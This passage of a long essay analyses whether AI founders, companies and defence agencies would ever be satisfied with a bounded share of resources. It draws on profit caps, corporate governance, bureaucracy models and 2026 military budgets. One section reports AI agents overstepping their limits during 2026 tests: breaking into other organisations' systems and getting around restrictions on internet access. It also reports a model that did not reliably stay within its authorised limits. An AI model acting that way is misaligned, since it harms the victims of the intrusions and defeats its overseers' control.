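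The promise arguably still has some legal force. On matters of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The Charter lists the promise under long-term safety, so a decision to stop competing might count as a safety matter. OpenAI hasn't said publicly how broadly it interprets the rule.

Keeping the promise would now be far more expensive than in 2018. OpenAI's nonprofit parent owns a stake worth close to $200 billion, which pays for its charitable work, and it will receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Handing the lead to a rival would probably destroy much of that value. The November essay praises competition as a source of progress and a safeguard against concentrated power, a respectable view but one that is hard to reconcile with a plan to stop competing. OpenAI also says it would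 rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that its pause in training in September 2026 came at a "real competitive cost". The pause is evidence that OpenAI will accept some competitive disadvantage for safety, but not that it would hand the lead to a rival.

### Whether grand aims leave room for others

People with grand aims may not have to fight if they want different things. The kind of bargain that divides galaxies between them could also work within the solar system. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so someone who wanted the Sun's whole output could leave Earth its sunlight and still have more than 99.9999999% of what they wanted. Bezos presents heavy industry in space as a way to protect Earth.

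However, such a bargain works only if neither side cares what happens in the other's territory. A movement that wants everyone to share its faith would regard even a distant unconverted planet as a failure. These missions also all need the same rockets, chips, power stations and engineers on Earth before they can use the resources of space, so groups whose long-term plans are compatible could still be rivals for the next decade.

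Agreement today also doesn't reliably predict agreement later. Forethought argues that people with different moral views now support many of the same things, such as health and wealth, because these are useful for almost any aim. Once everyone has enough of them, the views diverge. Someone who wants as much pleasure in the world as possible and someone who wants people's preferences fulfilled would both cure diseases first, but might eventually want very different kinds of lives to exist.

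Outside pressure can moderate an ideology. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until 1890. That year, under heavy pressure from the US government, its president announced that God had revealed the practice should end. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so the new rule seems to have changed what believers wanted as well as what they did. But the pressure worked because the government was much stronger than the Church, and there may be no one with that advantage over a movement that controls the most advanced AI.

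People with grand aims also have ordinary wants, which may restrain them. They care about their families, friends and health, and most would rather not die to gain a galaxy's resources for their mission. But a mission with constant returns to resources can still dominate their choices when the stakes are very large, even if it motivates them only weakly. How much their ordinary wants restrain them depends on whether pursuing the mission puts those wants at risk.

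Suppose a leader gives 90% of the weight to an ordinary good life and 10% to a mission whose value is proportional to the share of resources it gets. A deal offers the good life and half the resources, which is worth 0.95 out of a possible 1. If a failed attempt to take everything would kill the leader, they need a better than 95% chance of success to try. If they would keep the good life even after failing, a chance of just over 50% is enough. A billionaire founder with a safe private fortune is usually closer to the second case, unless the contest could turn into a war or a catastrophe that no fortune would protect them from.

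## Companies: profit, growth and market selection

A company can seek ever more money even if none of its owners has a limitless mission. Many shareholders are ordinary savers with pensions or investment funds, and most people in Bain and Bongiorno's surveys thought $10 million or less would pay for an ideal life. Yet the companies these savers own seldom stop seeking more money once they reach a certain amount.

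### How satiable owners get an insatiable company

Shareholders want money for different things, such as retirement, a church or a vintage car collection. They would disagree about how to spend the company's profits, but they can agree that more profit is better, so they tell managers to increase it. A shareholder who already has enough money can sell their shares, probably to someone who wants more.

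Owning small pieces of many companies also removes most of the caution that comes with bounded utility. Suppose a saver with γ = 2 has a total wealth of 1, of which 0.01 is in one company. The company can take a gamble that doubles its value if it succeeds and ruins it if it fails. The gamble would leave the saver with 1.01 or 0.99, and the saver would favour it if its chance of success were above 50.5%. If all the saver's wealth were in that company, the saver would favour the gamble only if it were certain to succeed. A company whose owners are cautious but diversified can therefore behave almost as if its utility were linear in profit.

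This holds only if the damage stays within the company. A gamble that could cause a war or a worldwide disaster threatens everything the saver owns. Savers who hold shares in several competing AI companies also gain little when one takes business from another, so they have some reason to prefer that the companies agree not to race.

Owners may also care how a company makes its money. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should make as much as they can within the law and ethical custom, and let shareholders do good with the proceeds. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, reply that money often can't undo the harm done in making it. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings could let Walmart sell high-capacity magazines and spend the profits on gun control, but not selling the magazines may be more effective.

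In their example, a company can make $150 and cause $60 of pollution, or make $100 and cause none. A shareholder who values avoiding a dollar of harm to others at more than five sixths of a dollar of profit would vote for the clean option. But a buyer who cares only about money could offer $120 for the clean company, threaten to pay less to anyone who holds out, and then switch to the dirty option. Each small shareholder knows their own decision almost certainly won't affect the outcome, so they sell, even if most of them would have voted against the change. Buying a polluting company to clean it up loses money, since the buyer would have to pay $150 for a company that would then make only $100.

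Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They add that American law and takeover defences have made such bids much harder, and they recommend letting shareholders vote on company policy. In their later *The New Corporate Governance*, they observe that some shareholders now press companies for changes that may lower market value.

Hart and Zingales's objection is more about what owners will do for money than about how much they want. Someone who votes against dirty profit still prefers $200 of clean profit to $100. The objection also does not apply where shareholders have no say. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's planned stock-market listing would give the public shares with no say in how the company is run. Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in, so they would expect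 even conscientious buyers to pay full price for such shares.

### Why managers, lenders and investors want growth

Managers may want a company to be larger than its owners would choose. The economist William Baumol suggested in 1959 that managers maximise sales as long as profits are high enough to satisfy shareholders, partly because pay and prestige tend to rise with company size. For example, a company that makes a profit of $10 billion on sales of $50 billion might expand to sales of $80 billion but make only $8 billion. A manager maximising profit would not expand, but Baumol's managers would if shareholders were willing to accept $8 billion. Robin Marris argued in 1964 that managers seek growth, and that fear of a takeover restrains them if growth depresses the share price.

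Michael Jensen (1986) argued that managers with cash left over after funding every project likely to pay for itself often spend it on projects that lose value. Returning the cash to shareholders would reduce the resources the managers control. His main example was the American oil industry, which kept exploring when the returns no longer covered the cost of capital, and bought businesses in fields such as retailing and office equipment.

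Jensen saw debt as a remedy because interest payments use up cash that managers might otherwise waste. But debt also stops a company from deciding that it has earned enough. Hart and Zingales mention debt as a tool for founders who want future managers to pursue profit.

Long-term contracts can have the same effect. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies must submit before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, but had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so it would need about 25 years of revenue at that rate to cover the commitments. Revenue in the same months of 2025 was only $1.2 billion, so covering them may take far less time,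 but only if the company keeps growing.

Investors' expectations add to the pressure. The Los Angeles Times reports estimates of Anthropic's value as high as $2 trillion. By Mowshowitz's figures, the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. If cash flow stayed at that rate forever and investors required a 10% annual return, the company would be worth about $78 billion. About 96% of a $2 trillion valuation would therefore depend on future growth. If the managers announced that the company was large enough, they would destroy most of the value of its shares, including shares held by their own staff.

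### What competition selects for

Even if a company's owners and managers were willing to stop growing, the company might lose out to its competitors. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that companies survive if they make a profit, whatever their managers intended. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that companies which don't maximise their expected returns tend to lose resources, so economists can assume that the rest behave as if they were maximising theirs. If he was right, the motives of a company's founders make little difference to how it behaves in the long run.

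*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) presents a mathematical model that supports the opposite conclusion. In the model, each company has a stock of capital and uncertain earnings, and fails if the capital runs out. Profit means the payments that investors can expect over the company's life, with later payments counting for less. Each addition to a company's capital is less productive than the one before, so a profit maximiser builds up its capital to a certain level and pays out everything beyond that. Because its capital never grows past that level, a run of losses eventually uses it up and the company fails.

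A hypothetical example shows why the reserve matters so much. A company that faces a 1% chance of ruin every year has a 37% chance of surviving for a century and a 0.004% chance of surviving for a thousand years. If another company starts with the same risk but halves it each year by adding to its reserve, it has a 98% chance of surviving forever.

Investors will fund the more cautious company if it is productive enough. When a business can return 15% and investors can get only 10% elsewhere, its founder can pay them 10% and use the difference to build up reserves or pursue a cause. In Dutta and Radner's model, almost all the companies that survive for a long time didn't maximise profit.

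The result fails if anyone can copy the most productive company instantly and without limit, because investors would then fund only profit maximisers. The model also leaves out takeovers. The failures it predicts may take centuries, but the contest over advanced AI may last only a few years. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter found in 1982 that profit maximisers grow fastest and come to dominate if all companies have the same technology and reinvest their earnings.

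The founders of leading AI companies probably have some freedom now, because investors are eager to fund them. They will have less if competitors learn to copy their systems quickly. However, Dutta and Radner's result gives little reason to expect satiable companies. The survivors in their model differ from profit maximisers mainly in holding *more* capital, as protection against bad luck.

Competition can also reward companies for hurting each other. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a company with market power may outlast profit maximisers if it gives up some of its own profit to reduce theirs by more. A price war, for example, may leave every company poorer but improve the aggressor's position relative to the others.

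Hart and Zingales find one way competition can reduce the profit a company gives up by behaving well. Suppose a company can make 100 units at a cost of $5 each with a dirty method or $8 each with a clean one. At a price of $10, choosing the clean method reduces its profit by $300, from $500 to $200. If competition lowers the price to $6, the clean method would lose money, so a company that rejected the dirty method would have to close. Its owners would give up only $100 by closing it, so they may find it easier to do the right thing.

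The problem is harder with only two competitors, because a company that chooses the clean method may lose the whole market to a dirty competitor, which then does more damage than the first company would have done. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that someone else would otherwise do. Safety-minded AI companies face the same question when they argue that stopping would give the lead to someone less careful.

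In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is more dangerous if companies develop it in an economy that aims for endless growth. They would change the economic system instead of relying on each company's restraint. They recommend *satisficing*, which means aiming for enough instead of as much as possible, and caps on resource use. A company that tried this alone would still have to compete for funding with companies that offered investors more.

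### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI tried to build satiation into a company in March 2019, when it created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. It expected to need billions of dollars for computing power but wanted most of the value of AGI to benefit everyone. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the cap would go to the charity that controlled the company (OpenAI, 2019). Altman said in 2020 that OpenAI might capture all the future value in the universe, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have" (quoted in Not For Private Gain, *An Open Letter*).

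A cap on returns gives an investor a finite point of satiation, so an investor who can safely expect to reach the cap has no reason to gamble for more. But the cap didn't make OpenAI as a whole satiable, because the charity would receive everything above it and could always use more money for its mission.

The 100-fold limit applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap had fallen to single digits, and press reports in 2023 said it would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a sixfold cap would become a 230-fold cap after 20 years, so it would delay large returns more than limit them.

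In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would abolish its cap on investors' profits. In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many. He also said that making OpenAI's services widely available required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its unusual structure.

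The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. All now hold ordinary shares with no limit on returns.

In the exchange, Microsoft gave up a larger, capped share of OpenAI's profits for a smaller, uncapped one. It had invested more than $13 billion and was reportedly entitled to about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2025) valued its new stake at around $135 billion, about ten times the investment, which on paper already exceeds any single-digit cap. Microsoft's actual cap isn't public. If it was nine times $13 billion, the old claim could never have paid more than $117 billion, and the new one would pay more once OpenAI's total profits exceeded about $430 billion.

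The Foundation did the reverse, giving up its claim to everything above the caps. If OpenAI eventually paid out $100 trillion and the capped claims came to $1 trillion (both invented figures), the Foundation would have received 99% under the old terms but would receive 26% under the new ones, plus whatever its right to extra shares brought. In return, it now owns a valuable stake instead of a claim that might never have paid anything. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), while its grants that year came to about $41 million. It had held the shares for only two months by then, and Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, promised an initial $25 billion for health and protection against AI risks.

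We would expect OpenAI to drop its cap on investors' returns if Friedman's argument is right, because investors who can get unlimited returns elsewhere have little reason to accept limited ones. But OpenAI needed so much capital partly because it chose to compete on the largest scale. A smaller laboratory might have kept its cap, but it would have fallen behind the leading laboratories.

### Benefit status, Anthropic's trust and windfall promises

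OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations*, which have to weigh a stated public purpose alongside their shareholders' interests. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, uses the sale of Twitter to explain how they differ from ordinary corporations. Elon Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have given more weight to the public's interest.

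This status therefore allows a company to settle for less but does not require it to. Hart and Zingales doubt that such purposes can be clear, flexible and enforceable at the same time, since courts already give directors wide discretion. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. Mowshowitz reports that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The trust takes over only when enough founders have left. He thinks it looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Neither the trust nor the founders' shares limit how much Anthropic may earn, so any limit would have to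 come from the people in charge.

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute proposed the *Windfall Clause*, a promise by AI companies to give away a substantial part of any extremely large profits, such as those above 1% of world output. That is more than $1 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned, so the promise costs almost nothing to make, but it would give everyone else a share if profits ever grew that large.

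However, a promise like this would hardly change a company's willingness to gamble. Suppose a company can safely earn 10% of world output, or try for 20% and get nothing if it fails. Without a promise, a profit maximiser needs at least a 50% chance of success to take the gamble. If it has promised away half of everything above 1%, it keeps 5.5% by playing safe and 10.5% by winning, so it needs about a 52% chance. By contrast, a cap that limited its owners to 5% would make them satiable, because they would reach the cap by playing safe and have nothing to gain from the gamble.

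Anthropic's promise to put at least 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund, also reported by Boston 25 News, has the same limitation. At a valuation of $2 trillion, the fund would hold at least $100 billion, which could do a lot of good. But both the fund and the other shareholders would still gain from every further dollar of the company's value.

### Spending and pausing in 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's count after first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. This spending is weak evidence that the companies want resources without limit. A company would also spend heavily if it feared falling behind, or if it had more customers than it could serve, the situation Altman described at OpenAI in his 2025 letter.

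Anthropic's policy change in February is more informative. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that, under the new rules, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It was still willing to delay, but not to lose its position by delaying alone.

Dario Amodei took a similar view in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz finds the same position in Anthropic's listing documents, where the company also argues that it will lose to competitors unless its AI systems learn to improve themselves.

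Both companies did pause some work voluntarily. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and later said it had suspended riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI paused further training and other work with its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

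These decisions seem to reflect fear of harm and its consequences much more than a limited appetite for resources. The companies stopped particular activities after specific failures, and OpenAI said it would resume training once it had better safeguards. Neither set an amount of revenue or computing power that would be enough. During the autumn pause, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. In November, its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought it would be ready to go public in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

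A pure profit maximiser might have paused as well. If a pause costs $3 billion and removes a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost the company $500 billion, it avoids an expected loss of $10 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns investors that people could sue it over harm from its models. Customers, regulators and staff could also punish a company that looked reckless.

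Fear of liability and concern about harm lead to different decisions when a disaster would cost far more than the company is worth. A company worth $1 trillion might face a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost the world $50 trillion. It can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion, and it wouldn't spend $3 billion on a pause just to protect itself. If it cared about the harm, it would compare the $3 billion with an expected cost to the world of $50 billion. The pauses of 2026 don't show which motive the companies had, because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which threatened both the victims and the companies. Shelving a model before release shows foresight, but fear of liability could also lead a company to do that.

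Companies that would slow down only if their competitors did too could still reach an agreement, even if no share of resources would ever satisfy any of them. A common limit on the pace of development reduces a company's expected profit much less than stopping alone, because competitors can't use the delay to overtake it. The agreement would need inspections and penalties that outlast the current alarm, since any company that expected to get away with breaking it would still gain by doing so.

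## Government agencies and defence establishments

An army has no shareholders or potential buyers pushing it to grow. Its money comes from a *sponsor*, usually a legislature or a ruling party, which can refuse to pay. The people who run it may still want it to grow, for much the same reasons as company managers do. According to the best-known economic theory of government agencies, an agency gets as much money from its sponsor as it can.

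### The budget-maximising agency

The economist William Niskanen set out this theory in a paper, *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), and then in a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). In the paper, he lists things officials might want, such as salary, reputation, power and ease of making changes, and argues that a larger total budget brings more of all of them. He thinks this applies even to officials who care little about money and want to serve the public, because they need a budget to change anything.

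In Niskanen's model, an agency exchanges its whole output for a lump sum, so it can make its sponsor an all-or-nothing offer. The agency also knows its own costs, while the sponsor knows only how much it values the output. Niskanen called the US Department of Defense a "pure" agency of this kind because it doesn't sell its output by the unit, as a post office does.

Suppose a sponsor values Q units of output at 100Q − Q², and each unit costs 60. The next unit is worth 100 − 2Q, which equals its cost at the efficient output of 20. The sponsor would then get 1,600 of value for 1,200, a surplus of 400.

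The agency instead offers 40 units for 2,400. This covers its costs and equals the full value of the output, so the sponsor is no better off than if it had bought nothing. The last 20 units cost 1,200 but are worth only 800, and this loss of 400 cancels the surplus from the first 20. In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, an essay critical of the theory, Friedman explains that the agency exaggerates the cost of a smaller output to stop the sponsor from asking for 20 units.

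If each unit cost only 40, the agency could cover the cost of up to 60 units. But the sponsor's valuation peaks at 2,500, for 50 units, so producing more would not bring in more money. The agency would deliver 50 units at a cost of 2,000 and find a way to spend the other 500. Niskanen expects an agency in this position to care about costs only to make sure they use up the budget.

The agency therefore always wants a larger budget, but the sponsor's valuation of its output limits how much it can get. A sponsor a thousand times richer would grant the same budget if it still valued the output at 100Q − Q². If its valuation rose to 200Q − Q², however, the budget would rise from 2,400 to 10,000. The agency has far more to gain from raising the sponsor's valuation of its work than from doing the work more cheaply.

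Niskanen's 1968 model contains no uncertainty, so we can't infer from it how an agency would choose between a safe budget and a gamble. Officials who always prefer a larger budget might still have bounded utility and refuse to risk the budget they have.

### What officials may want instead

According to the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2013), Niskanen began the book with a passive sponsor and later allowed the sponsor's members to pursue their own interests. Many critics think he still gave the sponsor too little power. Conybeare points out in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that the result holds only if the agency can charge the sponsor the full value of every unit. A sponsor that could insist on buying 20 units at 60 each would keep its surplus. Miller and Moe treat the budget as a bargain between the agency and its sponsor in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size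 of Government*. In their model, agencies that want the largest possible budget don't necessarily produce too much, and the legislature does more to determine how far government grows.

Other critics doubt that officials want the largest budget. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in 1974 that managers want *slack*, the part of the budget left after covering the minimum cost of their output, which they can spend on extra staff, comfortable offices or favourite projects. Niskanen later moved towards this view. With the valuation and the cost of 60 from the example above, the two kinds of agency behave as follows.

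| Aim | Output | Budget | Minimum cost | Slack | Sponsor's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the sponsor efficiently | 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 | 400 |
| Largest budget | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Most slack | 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 | 0 |

An agency that wants slack costs its sponsor as much as one that wants a large budget, but it has no reason to produce more weapons than the sponsor needs. It may also be easier to satisfy, since there is a limit to how comfortable an office can get, though there may be no limit to what it would spend on favourite projects.

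The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that many agency heads value autonomy above money. They want a task that is clearly theirs, with few rivals and few outsiders telling them how to do it. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI until 1972, kept it out of drug enforcement, although the work would have brought more money and agents. He feared it would expose his agents to corruption. An agency like this might accept a modest guaranteed budget if the guarantee also protected its independence.

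Patrick Dunleavy argued in 1991 that senior officials would rather shape their agency than enlarge it. In his account, they prefer interesting work in a small, elite office close to political power to managing thousands of staff. He also argued that they gain most from the core budget, which pays for their own staff and offices, and much less from money that goes straight to contractors. This suggests that defence officials have less reason to fight for a large order of computer chips than the company selling the chips does.

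André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected many tests of these theories in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991). The evidence supports the modest claim that agencies usually ask for more money than they have. It gives much weaker support to Niskanen's stronger claims that officials benefit personally from larger budgets and that they get what they ask for. In 2002, Julie Dolan found that senior US federal executives wanted less spending than the public did in most areas, though officials who favour a smaller government can still want more money for their own agency.

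Budget requests are a poor measure of how much agencies want, because agencies expect cuts. An agency that would be fully satisfied with a budget of 100 but expects to lose a tenth of whatever it requests will ask for about 111.

### Four decades of American military spending

Few agencies are as large as the US armed forces, and their sponsor has changed its wishes several times. The table shows military spending from annual appropriations as a share of national output, using data from the Congressional Research Service's *President's FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context* (2026).

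| Fiscal year | Share of output | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6.0% | Peak of Ronald Reagan's build-up |
| 1991 | 5.2% | Last year of the Soviet Union |
| 1999 | 2.9% | Lowest point after the Cold War |
| 2010 | 4.6% | Wars in Afghanistan and Iraq |
| 2025 | 2.9% | Latest completed year in the data |
| 2026 | 2.8% | Estimate |
| 2027 | 3.1% | President's proposal |

The figures for recent years are somewhat too low because they leave out *mandatory* funding, which Congress grants outside the annual appropriations process. A 2025 act gave defence extra mandatory funding worth about 0.6% of one year's GDP.

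US military spending fell by more than half as a share of output between 1986 and 1999, and by about a quarter after inflation. The decline started too early to be explained by a satisfied military asking for less once the Soviet threat faded. The Congressional Research Service dates it to the mid-1980s, when concern was growing about cost overruns and government deficits. In February 1986, Reagan told Congress that he had "reluctantly agreed" to no increase after inflation (Huber 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*). A 1990 law capped the amounts that Congress could appropriate.

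The military did offer some cuts itself. In 1990, General Colin Powell, its highest-ranking officer, planned to shrink the armed forces by about a quarter. His plan could be a sign of satiation, but Powell also expected Congress to cut more deeply if the military offered nothing. In 1993, the Pentagon adopted a new standard, the ability to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time. This looks like goal succession, as when the March of Dimes moved on to birth defects once there was a polio vaccine.

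The fall therefore seems to have resulted much more from the sponsor's decisions than from any limit on what the armed forces wanted. It also suggests that the sponsor's own demand for defence is partly satiable, because Congress bought less when the danger receded. That demand rose again just as quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

A falling share of output can still mean more resources. The American economy was about 2.7 times as large in 2025 as in 1986, so half the share bought roughly 30% more. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes its proposal as the largest annual defence appropriation in US history after inflation, but criticises its 3.22% share of output as well below the Cold War average. By this measure, the military could become a thousand times richer and still appear to be falling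 behind if the economy grew faster. If the economy grew a thousandfold, 3% of it would be 30 times today's entire output.

### The request for 2027 and its AI spending

In April 2026, the Trump administration requested $1.5 trillion for defence in the 2027 fiscal year, roughly 4.5% of GDP. The Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War, said this was 42% more than the year before. Its head, Pete Hegseth, said the money would "expand American military dominance for decades to come". Dominance depends on strength relative to rivals, so no fixed amount of money can secure it if they are growing too.

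The trade publication MeriTalk reports that $58.5 billion of the request is for AI and joint command systems, including $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal" of government-owned computing infrastructure. That $46 billion is about 6% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026 alone, so the Pentagon would remain a small buyer of computing power compared with them.

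The sharpest increase is for autonomous weapons. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the budget of a little-known office that works with special forces to test such systems would grow about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. This is apparently the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office. Whitney, a Pentagon official, justified the wider investment in drones to DefenseScoop (2026) by pointing to the war in Ukraine, where drones fight other drones cheaply and in large numbers.

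This request is weak evidence of what generals and officials want, because the president chose the total. The request also seems to exceed what the department can readily use. The Senate committee notes that the department had committed only half of the extra money almost a year after Congress granted it in the 2025 act.

Most of the new AI and drone money depends on *reconciliation*, which lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $46 billion for AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion for drone production in the reconciliation part of the request. By mid-November, Republicans still disagreed about whether to go ahead, and Democrats, who had just won both chambers of the next Congress, opposed the overall level of spending, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security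 Outlook* (2026).

Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reports that Trump insisted in early December that the $1.5 trillion "cannot be cut!", but that the reconciliation bill appeared to have reached a dead end. Defense Daily also reports that the leading Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations panel expected a final total closer to $1 trillion. The Senate committee's bill would give the autonomous weapons office an additional $3 billion, a small fraction of the request.

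Congress can still say no to the military. But its refusal had a lot to do with party politics and a dispute over the war with Iran, and little to do with any judgement that the country has enough AI. In some areas, senators also wanted to spend more than the president did. The committee added about $92 billion to the part of the request that goes through annual appropriations, though most of this seems to be money the president had sought through reconciliation.

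### Threat inflation and the suppliers

Niskanen expected officials to spend much of their time promoting their agency's services, because a small change in how much the sponsor values those services can multiply the agency's budget. His examples include claims that the country must meet some military "requirement" whatever it costs. Political scientists call it *threat inflation* when leaders or agencies make a danger seem greater or more urgent than a disinterested analyst would judge it.

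During the American "missile gap" debate of the late 1950s, each military service's estimate of Soviet missiles matched its interest in the budget. The Air Force, which stood to receive most of the new long-range missiles, estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have a great many. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave much lower estimates. By September 1961, American intelligence had satellite photographs and put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, far below what the Air Force had predicted.

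In the 1960s, by contrast, American forecasts usually underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, as Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974. Agencies that always exaggerated threats wouldn't have made this mistake. Honest caution can also look like exaggeration. An officer who thinks underestimating a rival is ten times as bad as overestimating it will plan for more missiles than they expect the rival to build.

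Contractors have their own reasons to raise demand. In another of Niskanen's numerical examples, suppliers charge more as the agency buys more, and they earn a surplus of about 3,472 from a budget-maximising agency compared with 1,250 from a competitive industry. He therefore expected suppliers to help the agency promote its work. American defence companies spend more than $100 million a year on lobbying, a small fraction of the hundreds of billions they receive in contracts. In announcing its 2027 request, the Department of War twice promised hundreds of thousands of jobs, a benefit unrelated to any military threat.

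Congress can want more weapons than the military does because building them provides local jobs. In 2012, the Army's chief of staff, Ray Odierno, told Congress that the Army didn't need more upgraded tanks for the time being, which a budget-maximising agency would not have done. Congress paid for them anyway to keep a production line open.

But contractors' influence has clear limits. They could not prevent the cuts of the 1990s, when mergers reduced the number of leading American contractors from 51 to 5. In 1990, James Lindsay studied votes on nuclear weapons programmes and found that legislators' ideology explained their votes much better than contracts in their districts did. In 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence policy bill included a ban on share buybacks and dividends by defence companies, which the companies are very unlikely to have lobbied for.

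The evidence is thinner for AI. A technology company that sells to the military gains if Congress believes that China is about to overtake the United States, but the belief may still be true. Exaggerated claims about a rival's AI may last longer than the missile gap did, because outsiders could check the missile gap by counting launchers in photographs, which don't show how good an AI system is.

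### China

China's government announced a military budget of 1.78 trillion yuan for 2025, about $250 billion, a rise of 7.2%. Outside estimates are higher because the official budget leaves out some costs. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put China's spending in 2024 at $314 billion, or about 1.7% of GDP, and said it had grown for thirty years in a row. The Pentagon estimated $330 billion to $450 billion for the same year. American spending in 2025 was about $954 billion by SIPRI's method, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation.

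China's economy also grew quickly during those thirty years, and the military's share of it stayed fairly low, so the growth in military spending doesn't show that the Chinese army is insatiable. The army's sponsor, the Communist Party, has also imposed severe cuts. In 1985, Deng Xiaoping announced that the army would lose a million soldiers and told its commanders to wait for more money until the economy had developed.

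China publishes no total for its military AI spending. The best-known outside estimate, made in 2021 by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew on Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 and put spending on AI-related systems at more than $1.6 billion a year. The records left out secret contracts, and AI has changed so much since then that the figure is a poor guide to spending in 2026. This uncertainty encourages high estimates, because an American official who overstates Chinese spending is unlikely to be proved wrong.

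Deng's cuts left army units short of money, so they ran hotels, farms and factories until Jiang Zemin ordered them to give up their businesses in 1998. A sponsor can restrain an agency by refusing it money only if the agency has no other income. An army that controlled automated mines and factories might need much less from its sponsor, and if it were resource-hungry, it would then have lost its only limit.

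### What an agreement would cost an agency

An agreement between rival states to limit AI weapons would make the world safer but also make defence less valuable to the agency's sponsor. Suppose it lowers the sponsor's valuation in the example above from 100Q − Q² to 80Q − Q². The budget-maximising agency's budget then falls from 2,400 to 1,200. The agency therefore has good reason to oppose the agreement, or to emphasise every sign that the other side is cheating, even if both governments would be satisfied with a guaranteed share.

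The sponsor could offer the agency new work in return. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their medium-range missiles, the Pentagon created an On-Site Inspection Agency to check that the Soviets complied. Its officials had a stake in keeping the treaty in force. Inspections of data centres could give some military and intelligence officials a similar stake, particularly those who care more about interesting work and a clear mission than about the size of their budget.

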